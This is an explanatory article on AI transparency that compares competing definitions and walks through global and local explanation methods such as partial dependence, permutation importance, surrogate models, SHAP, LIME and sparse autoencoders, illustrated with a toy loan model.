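# Transparency of AI systems: global and local explanations of models, and stakeholder-based standards such as IEEE 7001

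## What transparency means: a property of a model or information for a person

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can find out what a system does, how it reaches its outputs and how its makers built it. Computer scientists mostly apply the word to the model, the mathematical object at the centre of the system, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making models understandable. People who write standards mostly apply it to the information that a particular person receives. IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets separate requirements for users, bystanders and experts such as accident investigators. The everyday word has a similar double sense. *Transparency and Explainability*, an AI ethics course from the Alan Turing Institute, starts from the dictionary, where an object is transparent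 if one can see through it and a process is transparent if it is open to inspection.

### Models, features and black boxes

Many automated decisions about people rely on supervised learning, which Lipton (2018) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A training algorithm takes in a large set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output, and produces a model, which is a function that gives outputs for new inputs. The separate items that make up an input are its features. For a loan application, these might be the applicant's income, existing debts and number of late payments. The model's output for one input is its prediction, which Molnar describes in *Terminology* as what the model "guesses" the answer should be. A prediction can be about the present, such as whether a scan taken this morning shows a tumour. To turn a prediction into a decision, the operator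 adds a rule, such as discarding every message whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds some threshold.

Training rewards correct outputs, whatever the model bases them on. Lipton imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on these pictures might label everything orange a basketball and still score well on new pictures from the same collection. A high test score therefore doesn't show what the model relies on.

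Looking further is hard, mainly because models are so large. A model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. In a neural network, the type of model behind image recognition and chatbots, the input passes through many layers of multiplication by these weights. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, concludes that no human can follow the path from input to output. The largest models are far beyond that scale. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Anyone may download the weights, but a person reading one per second would need nearly 90,000 years to read them all.

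Such a model is usually called a black box, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies it both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary models. Its example of a proprietary model comes from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's model. Disclosure removes secrecy but doesn't make a complicated model easier to understand. A bank's secret ten-line scoring formula would stop being a black box once the bank published it, but Kimi K3 remains one even though all its weights are public. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that opacity depends on who is looking. A developer may be unable to trace the computation, a scientist may find no scientific idea behind it, and a lay user may have no common-sense picture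 of it.

### Explaining a whole model or one decision

Researchers first sort explanations by scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, or a large population of them, while a local explanation describes why it gave a particular output for a particular input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the global kind with the SIR equations, a standard description of an epidemic. A few rates govern how people move from one group to another, so a reader who has the equations can work out what would happen if a rate changed. The textbook's local example is the question "Why did my loan get rejected?" Answering that question does not explain the system as a whole, but for deep neural networks a full global explanation is often impossible, while local ones remain feasible in what the textbook calls "somewhat sound ways".

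"Global" has a stricter and a looser meaning. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the stricter one, in which a person understands "the whole logic of a model" and can follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. The classic example is a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the features that ends in a prediction. *Methods Overview* uses the looser one, in which global methods describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. A reader offered a "global explanation" may expect the model's whole logic but get only this average, which can be correct without describing any individual case.

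A second distinction is between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Developers produce one by restricting the training algorithm to simple forms. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which often changes the inputs and records how the outputs change. Both approaches can provide global or local explanations. For example, a short tree is its own global explanation, and the path through it for one applicant is a local one.

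Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two to prefer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanation is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and that developers in those fields should build interpretable models instead. Part of the argument is that Rudin takes an explanation to be a second model that replicates most of the first model's behaviour. The explanation is then wrong about the rest, and the person reading it cannot tell which cases those are. Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, the technical term for how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

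Lipton is less sure of the line Rudin draws. Post-hoc explanation lets an operator keep an opaque model without giving up accuracy. It is also the only kind of explanation people can give for their own decisions, since they may decide by one process and explain by another. Supposedly simple models, such as a deep decision tree or a linear formula with many terms, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable number can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age or infancy. *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear formulas, "if at all". Whether a model counts as interpretable therefore depends on its size and its reader at least as much as on the algorithm that produced it.

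### Three words without fixed meanings

The vocabulary of transparency has never settled. In October 2026, Zhong still found in *GFGE* that some researchers separate interpretability from explainability and others use the words interchangeably. Three published sets of definitions differ widely. They come from Lipton, from NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023), and from *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, a study plan by Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021).

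| | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding of the mechanism by which the model works; the opposite of a black box | The broad heading, with transparency as one branch and post-hoc explanation as the other | Post-hoc: what else the model can tell a person |
| NIST | Availability of information about the system to the people who interact with it ("what happened") | Meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose ("why") | Account of the underlying mechanisms ("how") |
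| Lucic and colleagues | Insight into a model, through its behaviour or through the process of building it | Another name for insight into behaviour | Translation of that insight into something a person understands |

*Transparent AI* (2025), a Canadian white paper, reverses NIST's definitions, using interpretability for how the model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. A contract that required "explainability" would thus oblige a supplier to describe the mechanism under NIST's definition, but to give the reasons for single decisions under the white paper's. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) makes transparency the umbrella term for interpretability and explainability, whereas Lipton makes it a branch of interpretability. The medical review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property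 of the whole system and its governance and credits this view partly to Lipton, but Lipton's own definition covers only the model, its parts and the training algorithm.

Practitioners also disagree about definitions. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in industry and academia who work on software that handles human language. Seven said that explainability and interpretability mean the same thing, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of its output in a given case. The sample is small, but a survey in *Position* (2026) also suggests a lack of agreement. In 34 responses, researchers named six classes of explanation and 40 distinct methods, and according to that paper, the field has no agreed definition of an explanation.

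In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) suggest that the terminology is inconsistent because four communities have different motives. Developers want to test and debug their systems, and theorists want to understand neural networks. Ethicists, a group in which they include lawyers and policy-makers, want assurances of fairness and accountability. Users want to know whether to act on an output. Each community therefore means something different when it asks "why?" These differences explain much of the inconsistency, but not all of it. NIST and the Canadian white paper contradict each other even though both address organisations that adopt AI. According to the table of definitions in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026), Molnar used "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably in the *Interpretability* chapter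 of an earlier edition of his textbook, but calls explainability the stronger term in the 2025 edition.

Of these schemes, the distinction Lucic and colleagues draw between behaviour and process is the most useful in practice. Behaviour-based transparency gives insight into how a model makes its decisions, globally or locally. Process-based transparency covers how people built and maintain the model, including its intended use, the origin of its data, its performance measures and the team responsible. They suggest that an executive deciding whether to deploy a model might learn more from a model card, a short document containing such facts, than from a list of feature contributions for five sample inputs. This was a conjecture in a study plan and had not yet been tested. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable models with downloadable weights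 and found that none came with the full data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing what went into it, or have complete documentation of its data and testing without understanding how it makes its decisions.

### Two starting questions

Berente and colleagues (2021), whose definitions appear in the same table by Zschech and colleagues, distinguish opacity, interpretability and transparency more sharply than most. They treat opacity as a property of the algorithm. Interpretability depends on the particular reader, so a model can be interpretable for one person and not for another. Transparency depends on the algorithm's owner, who decides how much to disclose. On this view, a researcher who simplifies a model and a company that publishes its records are doing different things, though both are called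 transparency.

Computer scientists usually start by asking how a model works, then look for a method that answers that question. Standards such as IEEE 7001 start from who needs to know what, and the information can come from an analysis of the model, a user manual, a warning sign or a log file. The two approaches can share material. In an example from Lucic and colleagues, the same calculation of feature contributions yields a short ranked list for an end user and detailed plots for an engineer. But some of the information people need, such as the name of the person responsible for the model, can't be found by analysing it.

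Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, lists eight types of transparency. A developer wants to debug the system, and a user wants to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. A person affected by a decision wants to check it and perhaps challenge it. An expert investigating a crash by an autonomous car wants a trail of key data, which the car must have stored beforehand. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York on safety-critical systems, writes that developers need mostly global explanations and end users local ones. This is an expert's judgement and isn't based on data from either group.

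The last two types on Weller's list serve the company that deploys the system. One keeps users comfortable enough to stay, and the other steers them towards a purchase. Weller therefore separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary, and illustrates the danger with an experiment that Langer and colleagues published in 1978. Researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. They succeeded 60 per cent of the time when they gave no reason, 94 per cent when they said "because I'm in a rush", and 93 per cent when they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". If an explanation without content can satisfy people almost as well as a real one, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have learned anything about the system.

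### A toy loan model

To compare the two questions, suppose a bank uses a model with two features, the applicant's income (high or low) and the size of the loan (large or small). All four combinations are equally common among applicants. The model approves a large loan for a high income and a small loan for a low income, and refuses the other two combinations.

| Income | Loan | Output |
|---|---|---|
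| High | Large | Approve |
| High | Small | Refuse |
| Low | Large | Refuse |
| Low | Small | Approve |

As banking the rule is odd, but anyone can check it by hand, and neither feature settles the outcome without the other.

An applicant with a high income who is refused a small loan might ask which of those two facts counted against the application and what change would have led to approval. According to Lipton, people usually ask such questions to strengthen their next application or to contest a false premise, such as an income that the bank recorded wrongly. Someone who has only come into the branch with a friend might want to know whether software makes decisions there, whether it collects anything about visitors, and whom to ask about it. NIST includes such people when it extends transparency to individuals who do not realise that they are interacting with an AI system. An auditor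 would want the complete rule, the record of past decisions, the data behind the model, the name of whoever approved it for use, and the bank's grounds for refusing small loans to people with high incomes.

The four lines of the table are a complete global explanation, and the model is as interpretable as a model can be. The applicant can see from the table that a large loan would have gone through, but not what income the bank has on file. The auditor can see what the rule is, but not where it came from or whether the bank applied it correctly, and the table is of no use to the passer-by.

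## Global explanations: describing how a whole model behaves

The four-row loan table describes its model completely, but almost no real model can be described this way. In *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of his textbook, Molnar doubts that anyone can hold more than a handful of parameters in mind, or picture even a linear formula with five features. For anything larger, people look at one part or one aspect at a time. Manuals and test reports can also describe a system's general behaviour, but the methods in this section work from the model itself. They summarise its behaviour as a curve, a score or a smaller model, and each kind of summary leaves out different information.

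### The average effect of one feature

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. To draw the curve for income, an analyst takes a dataset of applicants, sets everyone's income to the same value, leaves the other features alone, runs the model on all the altered records and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of incomes gives the curve. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the calculation for feature *j* as

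$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{x,j})$$

where *f* is the model, *N* is the number of people in the dataset, and the term in brackets is person *i*'s record with feature *j* replaced by the value *x*. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of his textbook, Molnar applies the method to a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The curve for temperature rises until about 20 degrees Celsius, flattens, and drops slightly around 30.

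For the toy loan model, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The calculation for income then looks like this:

| | Income set to low | Income set to high |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for a large loan | 0 | 1 |
| Applicants for a small loan | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The curve is flat at 0.5, and so is the curve for loan size. An auditor who saw only these two plots might conclude that the model ignores both features, even though they are the only ones it uses.

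This happens because, as the first two rows show, a higher income helps everyone who wants a large loan and hurts everyone who wants a small one, and the two groups are equally big. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) produced the same result in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* with a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. In their simulated data, the outcome fell by 6 for each one-unit increase in one feature when a second feature was negative, and rose by 6 otherwise, but the partial dependence curve showed almost no effect.

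One remedy is to draw a separate curve for each person, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For the loan model, these curves form two crossing lines. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends adding ICE curves to a partial dependence plot or drawing one plot per subgroup. ICE curves show that people differ, but not which other feature makes them differ. Subgroup plots can show that if the analyst picks the right subgroups. Molnar's chapter gives an example from a model that predicts the sex of penguins, where a single curve for all the penguins would hide a difference between species. According to the model, a heavier Adelie penguin is less likely to be female, while weight makes little difference among Chinstraps.

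The curves are also only estimates. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by the model from errors caused by the data sample used to draw the plot. A bump in a curve may therefore disappear when the analyst retrains the model or uses another sample.

### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when it loses the information in a feature. The analyst records the model's error, shuffles one column of the data so that each person gets someone else's value, and records the error again. Hooker and Mentch define importance as the increase in error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the new error by the old one and call the ratio model reliance. A value of 2 means the error doubles, and a value of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend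 on the feature.

The toy example includes no record of who repaid their loans, so the natural yardstick is agreement with the model's original decisions, which starts at 100%. After a shuffle of the income column, about half the applicants have the same income as before and get the same decision. The rest have the opposite income, which reverses their decision. Agreement falls to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. (The ratio that Fisher and colleagues use has no value here, because the original error is zero.)

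Partial dependence shows no effect of income, while permutation importance shows a very large one. Both calculations are correct. Partial dependence averages the outputs, so each refusal that becomes an approval cancels an approval that becomes a refusal. Permutation importance counts changed decisions in either direction. A partial dependence curve can therefore be flat even if every individual decision changes.

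Permutation importance doesn't give the direction of a feature's effect, so income's score of 50 points doesn't show whether a higher income would help an applicant. It also can't separate a feature's own contribution from its interactions, as Molnar and colleagues point out. Shuffling the loan column also lowers agreement by 50 points, so the two scores add up to 100. Shuffling both columns at once still leaves 50% agreement, because each score includes the full effect of the interaction between the two features.

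Permutation importance based on error on new data can miss features that a model uses. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random features to predict a number unrelated to any of them. On new data, permutation importance rated every feature irrelevant because none made the model's predictions more accurate. Averaging local attributions showed that the model was still using the features. Permutation importance could therefore falsely reassure a regulator checking whether a lender's model uses a prohibited feature, if that feature influences decisions without improving them.

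A score for one model also doesn't show how important a feature is for the task, since equally accurate models may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict about equally well. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not its dominant factors. They couldn't inspect COMPAS itself, so their conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of the models they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

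### Records that could not exist

Partial dependence and permutation importance both feed the model altered records. In the loan example this causes no problems, because all four combinations occur among real applicants. In most datasets the features are correlated, so some of the altered records describe impossible people. A plot of walking speed against height may average over people who are two metres tall and weigh less than 50 kilograms. Hooker and Mentch note that a test of how much pregnancy matters, in a model that also includes gender, would run the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no such people, so the model's outputs for them are extrapolations.

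Hooker and Mentch measured how much correlated features distort importance rankings by simulating datasets of 2,000 records in which ten features had known weights. When the features were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked these two above three others that had the same weight as them, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly throughout. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is the usual combination in machine learning.

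An analyst can avoid the impossible records by retraining the model without the feature, or by shuffling its values only among people who are otherwise similar. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, also from Molnar's textbook, recommends replacing partial dependence with a curve that adds up small changes in the prediction, calculated at each point only from people whose real values lie nearby. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable.

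Some of these remedies, however, measure something different from ordinary shuffling. If two features are near-duplicates, each scores low when the analyst shuffles only among similar people, because either one adds little once the other is known. These scores describe the information in the data, whereas ordinary shuffling shows how the model uses each column, including on odd inputs. Ordinary shuffling may therefore suit a tester who is concerned about such inputs.

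### Training a simpler model to imitate the first

A surrogate model is an interpretable model that an analyst trains to reproduce the outputs of a black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes an early example, Trepan, which queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a more recent version. The algorithm first estimates what typical inputs look like. It starts with a decision tree that gives every input the same answer, then repeatedly picks an end point and splits it with a yes-or-no question about one feature. To choose the question, it generates new inputs that would reach that end point, runs the black box on them and picks the question that best separates the different outputs. It stops when the tree reaches a set size or when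 no question improves the tree.

The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same output. Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, since two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. It also doesn't measure accuracy. In one test by Bastani and colleagues, the black box was a random forest for diabetes risk that scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a surrogate that matched it exactly would have been equally poor at predicting diabetes. In another, where the model steered a car up a hill, the tree chose the same action 81.3% of the time. The trees also varied from run to run. Even with 20,000 generated inputs for each split, two trees extracted from the diabetes model shared only 67% of their questions on average, compared with 25% for an older algorithm.

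In its exact form, this procedure fails on the toy loan model. If the first question is about income, half the applicants in each branch are approvals, just as before the question. The same is true of loan size. Since neither question improves the tree on its own, the algorithm stops with a tree that gives everyone the same answer and agrees with the model half the time, even though a tree with both questions would match the model perfectly. In practice, chance imbalances in the generated inputs would usually make one question look slightly useful, and adding the other would then make the tree match the model.

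Methods that search over whole trees instead of adding one question at a time avoid this problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proposes reusing such methods to build surrogates. It also reports that Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn any random forest into a single decision tree with identical outputs. That tree is a global explanation in the strict sense, but it may be too large to read. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a surrogate that follows the model more closely tends to be larger and harder to read, while a simple one may miss regions where the model behaves differently.

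A surrogate may also be wrong on the cases that matter most. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for surrogates that would make a biased model look fair. The model predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the gap between the shares of men and women who received the favourable prediction, which was 13 percentage points for the model. Their best surrogate, a short list of if-then rules, agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most influential feature in the model and the least influential in the surrogate. The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where a surrogate with less than half the model's unfairness matched only 74.8% of its predictions.

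Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends using a surrogate as a tool for deriving statements about the original model, not as the explanation. The distinction mattered in the fairwashing experiment, where the statement "gender has little influence" was true of the rule list but false of the model. An auditor could have discovered this without any explanation, by comparing the model's outputs for men and women.

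### Averaging local attributions

A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to one output. Analysts often turn these local explanations into a global one by averaging them over many people. The most common version uses SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The analyst drops the minus signs before averaging, so the result measures how far a feature typically moves the output in either direction.

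In the loan model, the average output is 0.5, so an approval is 0.5 above average and a refusal is 0.5 below. Shapley values split this difference equally between the two features, so income receives +0.25 for each approved applicant and −0.25 for each refused one. These values average to zero, which is as uninformative as the flat curve. The average of their absolute values is 0.25 for both features, which correctly shows that the model uses both equally but does not show that they work only in combination.

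*φ-Table* (2025) observes that analysts still mostly report these averages as a ranking by size, without direction, uncertainty or stability. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that the ranking also conflates how large an effect is with how many people it affects. A feature that moves the output by 0.5 for 2% of people has the same average as one that moves it by 0.01 for everybody. In a model of mortality risk, that paper found that features with low global importance could be among the most important for a particular person. It recommends replacing each feature's single bar with a dot for every person, which shows both how large an effect is and how common it is.

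More basically, a low average doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a two-feature model for data points that all lie on a ring. The model's output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point on the ring. The usual SHAP calculation also evaluates the model away from the ring, where there are no data, and the researchers chose the outputs there so that the first feature's contributions cancelled out.

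Their remedy is to shuffle every column independently before calculating the values, which spreads the data over all combinations of features. They prove that if the average is then zero, the model's output doesn't depend on the feature for any of these combinations, and if it is small, removing the feature has little effect. Hooker and Mentch warn against this kind of shuffling, which can create impossible records. Such records distort a ranking of how much features matter for real people, but they help to establish whether a model uses a feature at all. Shuffling changes nothing on the loan data, which already contains all combinations.

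### The case for interpretable models

An interpretable model needs none of these reconstructions, which is a large part of Rudin's case for using one. Bastani and colleagues raise the usual objection that interpretable models are often less accurate, but Molnar and colleagues collect evidence against it. In Hand's comparison on a standard collection of datasets, simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Other studies cited by Molnar and colleagues found that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, predicted heart disease and abnormal fetal growth as well as more complex methods did, and that simple models were competitive for credit scoring.

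These examples mostly involve tables of records with named features, as a loan model does, and Rudin's argument is strongest for such data. The figure of 90% still leaves room for a loss that would matter in medicine, so the question needs a separate answer for each application. Molnar and colleagues advise developers to start with a simple model and accept a complex one only if the gain in accuracy matters. As a middle option, they recommend generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. A reader can inspect each curve, and averaging hides no effects, because the model contains no interactions unless the developer adds them. However, an additive model without an interaction term must get at least one of the four combinations in the toy loan rule wrong. Adding the term lets it reproduce the rule exactly and show the interaction openly.

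Language models are a harder case because they take in free text, which has no short list of named features, and their skill depends on billions of weights. *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, still recommends interpretable models where they are feasible, but concedes that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. Post-hoc methods are therefore often the only ones available. Rudin's original argument about criminal justice and healthcare still mostly holds where developers use tabular data, but it is weaker when a hospital or court adopts a language model for the same task.

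### Finding concepts inside a language model

Much recent work on explaining language models looks at the numbers inside the model instead of its inputs and outputs. *Position* used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The most common topic, at 31%, was concept-based explanation, which includes sparse autoencoders.

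A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Single numbers in this list are hard to interpret, because each tends to take part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to rewrite the list in a more readable form. One half, the encoder, converts the activations *x* into a much longer list *z*. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

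$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises activity in *z*, so that for any given word almost all its entries are zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. The network therefore has to describe each word with a few entries chosen from a very large stock.

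Researchers then run a large body of text through the language model and collect the passages on which each entry is most active. Suppose one entry responds to passages about Texas and to little else. They label it "Texas", and can test the label by raising or lowering that entry, putting the altered activations back into the model and checking whether its output changes to match. The labelled entries make up an inventory of concepts. (Researchers usually call the entries features, though they are not features of the input.)

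The inventory is global because the same entries apply to every text the model processes, while the few active on one prompt give a local description. Like a surrogate, the autoencoder is only an approximation, and the inventory omits whatever it fails to reconstruct from the activations. The inventory also depends on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the entries were shared between runs. They conclude that such an inventory is a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

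An inventory also lists parts without explaining how the model combines them. For the toy loan model, the inventory might contain "high income" and "large loan", but a reader would still not know that the bank approves an application only when both are present or both are absent.

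## Local explanations: accounting for a single decision

Suppose an applicant with a low income asks the toy bank for a large loan, and the model's output is a rejection. A curve or score that covers all applicants is of little use to this person, who wants an account of one output. Local methods produce that account by running the model on other inputs and comparing the results, and they differ mainly in which other inputs they use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) sorts feature attributions into two groups on this basis. Methods such as LIME approximate the model near the input, while methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be very different from it. Anchors and counterfactual explanations also rely on other inputs, but anchors produce a rule and counterfactual explanations produce a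 changed input, instead of a list of scores.

### LIME: a simple fit around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a method for explaining single decisions of black-box models. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one input and shows the user the weights. The idea is that a weighted sum can roughly match a complex model close to that input, just as a curve looks almost straight if one zooms in far enough.

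The analyst first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. LIME makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off, which means deleting words or greying out patches. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits the sum. The explanation is the simple model *g* that minimises

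$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *f* is the black box, *x* is the original input, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list showing which parts of the copy are on (1) or off (0). *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last term, *Ω*, penalises complexity. In practice it is a cap on how many parts may receive a score.

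Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of new messages. For one message, however, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Explaining a single output revealed a flaw in the dataset that was not apparent from the classifier's accuracy.

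The toy loan model shows how much LIME's explanation depends on the neighbourhood. The application has two parts, "low income" and "large loan", and switching one off means replacing it with the alternative, so only four records are possible. The model refuses the original application and the one with both parts changed, and approves the two with a single change. If LIME uses each record once, the fitted scores are as follows.

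| Weight of a record with one change | Weight of the record with two changes | Score for low income | Score for large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

With equal weights, the result is as uninformative as the flat partial dependence curve. In a very narrow neighbourhood, each score approaches −1, which correctly describes what happens if the applicant changes one feature but not the other. The analyst chooses the width, and a user who sees only the scores cannot tell what it was.

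Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME's explanations can't capture some behaviour. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. A model may also be so irregular that no weighted sum fits it well, even close to the input. LIME can measure how well the sum matches the model's outputs on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this figure to the user.

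### SHAP: dividing up the distance from a baseline

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a model's output as a constant plus one number per feature. They then set out three properties the numbers should have. First, the constant and the numbers should add up exactly to the model's output. Second, a missing feature should receive zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the values of the other features, its number should not fall. This third property is called consistency. Once the analyst has decided how to represent a missing feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

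SHAP starts from the average output over the baseline, usually the training data. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how the average moves. Let *v(J)* be the average output when the features in the set *J* have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the baseline. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr]$$

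where *F* is the set of all features and *d* is their number. The difference in square brackets is the effect of revealing *j* when the features in *J* are already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before *j*.

Two features can be revealed in only two orders. The model's average output for all applicants is 0.5. Revealing the low income first leaves the average at 0.5, because the model approves half of all low-income applicants. Revealing the large loan next lowers it to 0. In the other order, the loan leaves the average at 0.5 and the income lowers it to 0.

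| Order | Average output | Change due to income | Change due to loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then loan | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Loan, then income | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mean of both orders | | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each feature therefore receives −0.25, and 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 gives the actual output of 0.

The number of sets to evaluate doubles with every feature and exceeds a billion at 30 features, so software estimates the values. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original, while Kernel SHAP favors copies with nearly all or nearly none of the applicant's features. SHAP is therefore local because it explains one output, not because it studies the model close to one input.

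Lundberg and Lee define the average over people who share the features already revealed, then simplify the calculation by assuming the features are independent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version that fills in the remaining features without regard to the known ones. This can create the impossible records that Hooker and Mentch warn about. In the toy loan model, both versions give −0.25 because all four combinations are equally common.

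The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of neighbourhood does in LIME. An analyst can repeat the calculation for the same refusal with a single person as the baseline instead of the whole population.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Value for income | Value for loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Low income, small loan | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| High income, large loan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
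| High income, small loan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The size of the loan accounts for the whole difference if the baseline is a low-income applicant for a small loan. If the baseline is a high-income applicant for a small loan, there is no difference to divide up, because the model refuses that applicant too. A letter telling the applicant that income "counted 0.25 against you" would therefore be incomplete unless it also named the baseline.

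### Integrated gradients: adding up small changes

For neural networks, a faster approach is to use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. Software for training neural networks already computes such rates. But the gradient at the input can miss the reason for an output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a model with one feature whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At a feature value of 2, the gradient is zero, even though only that feature could have raised the output.

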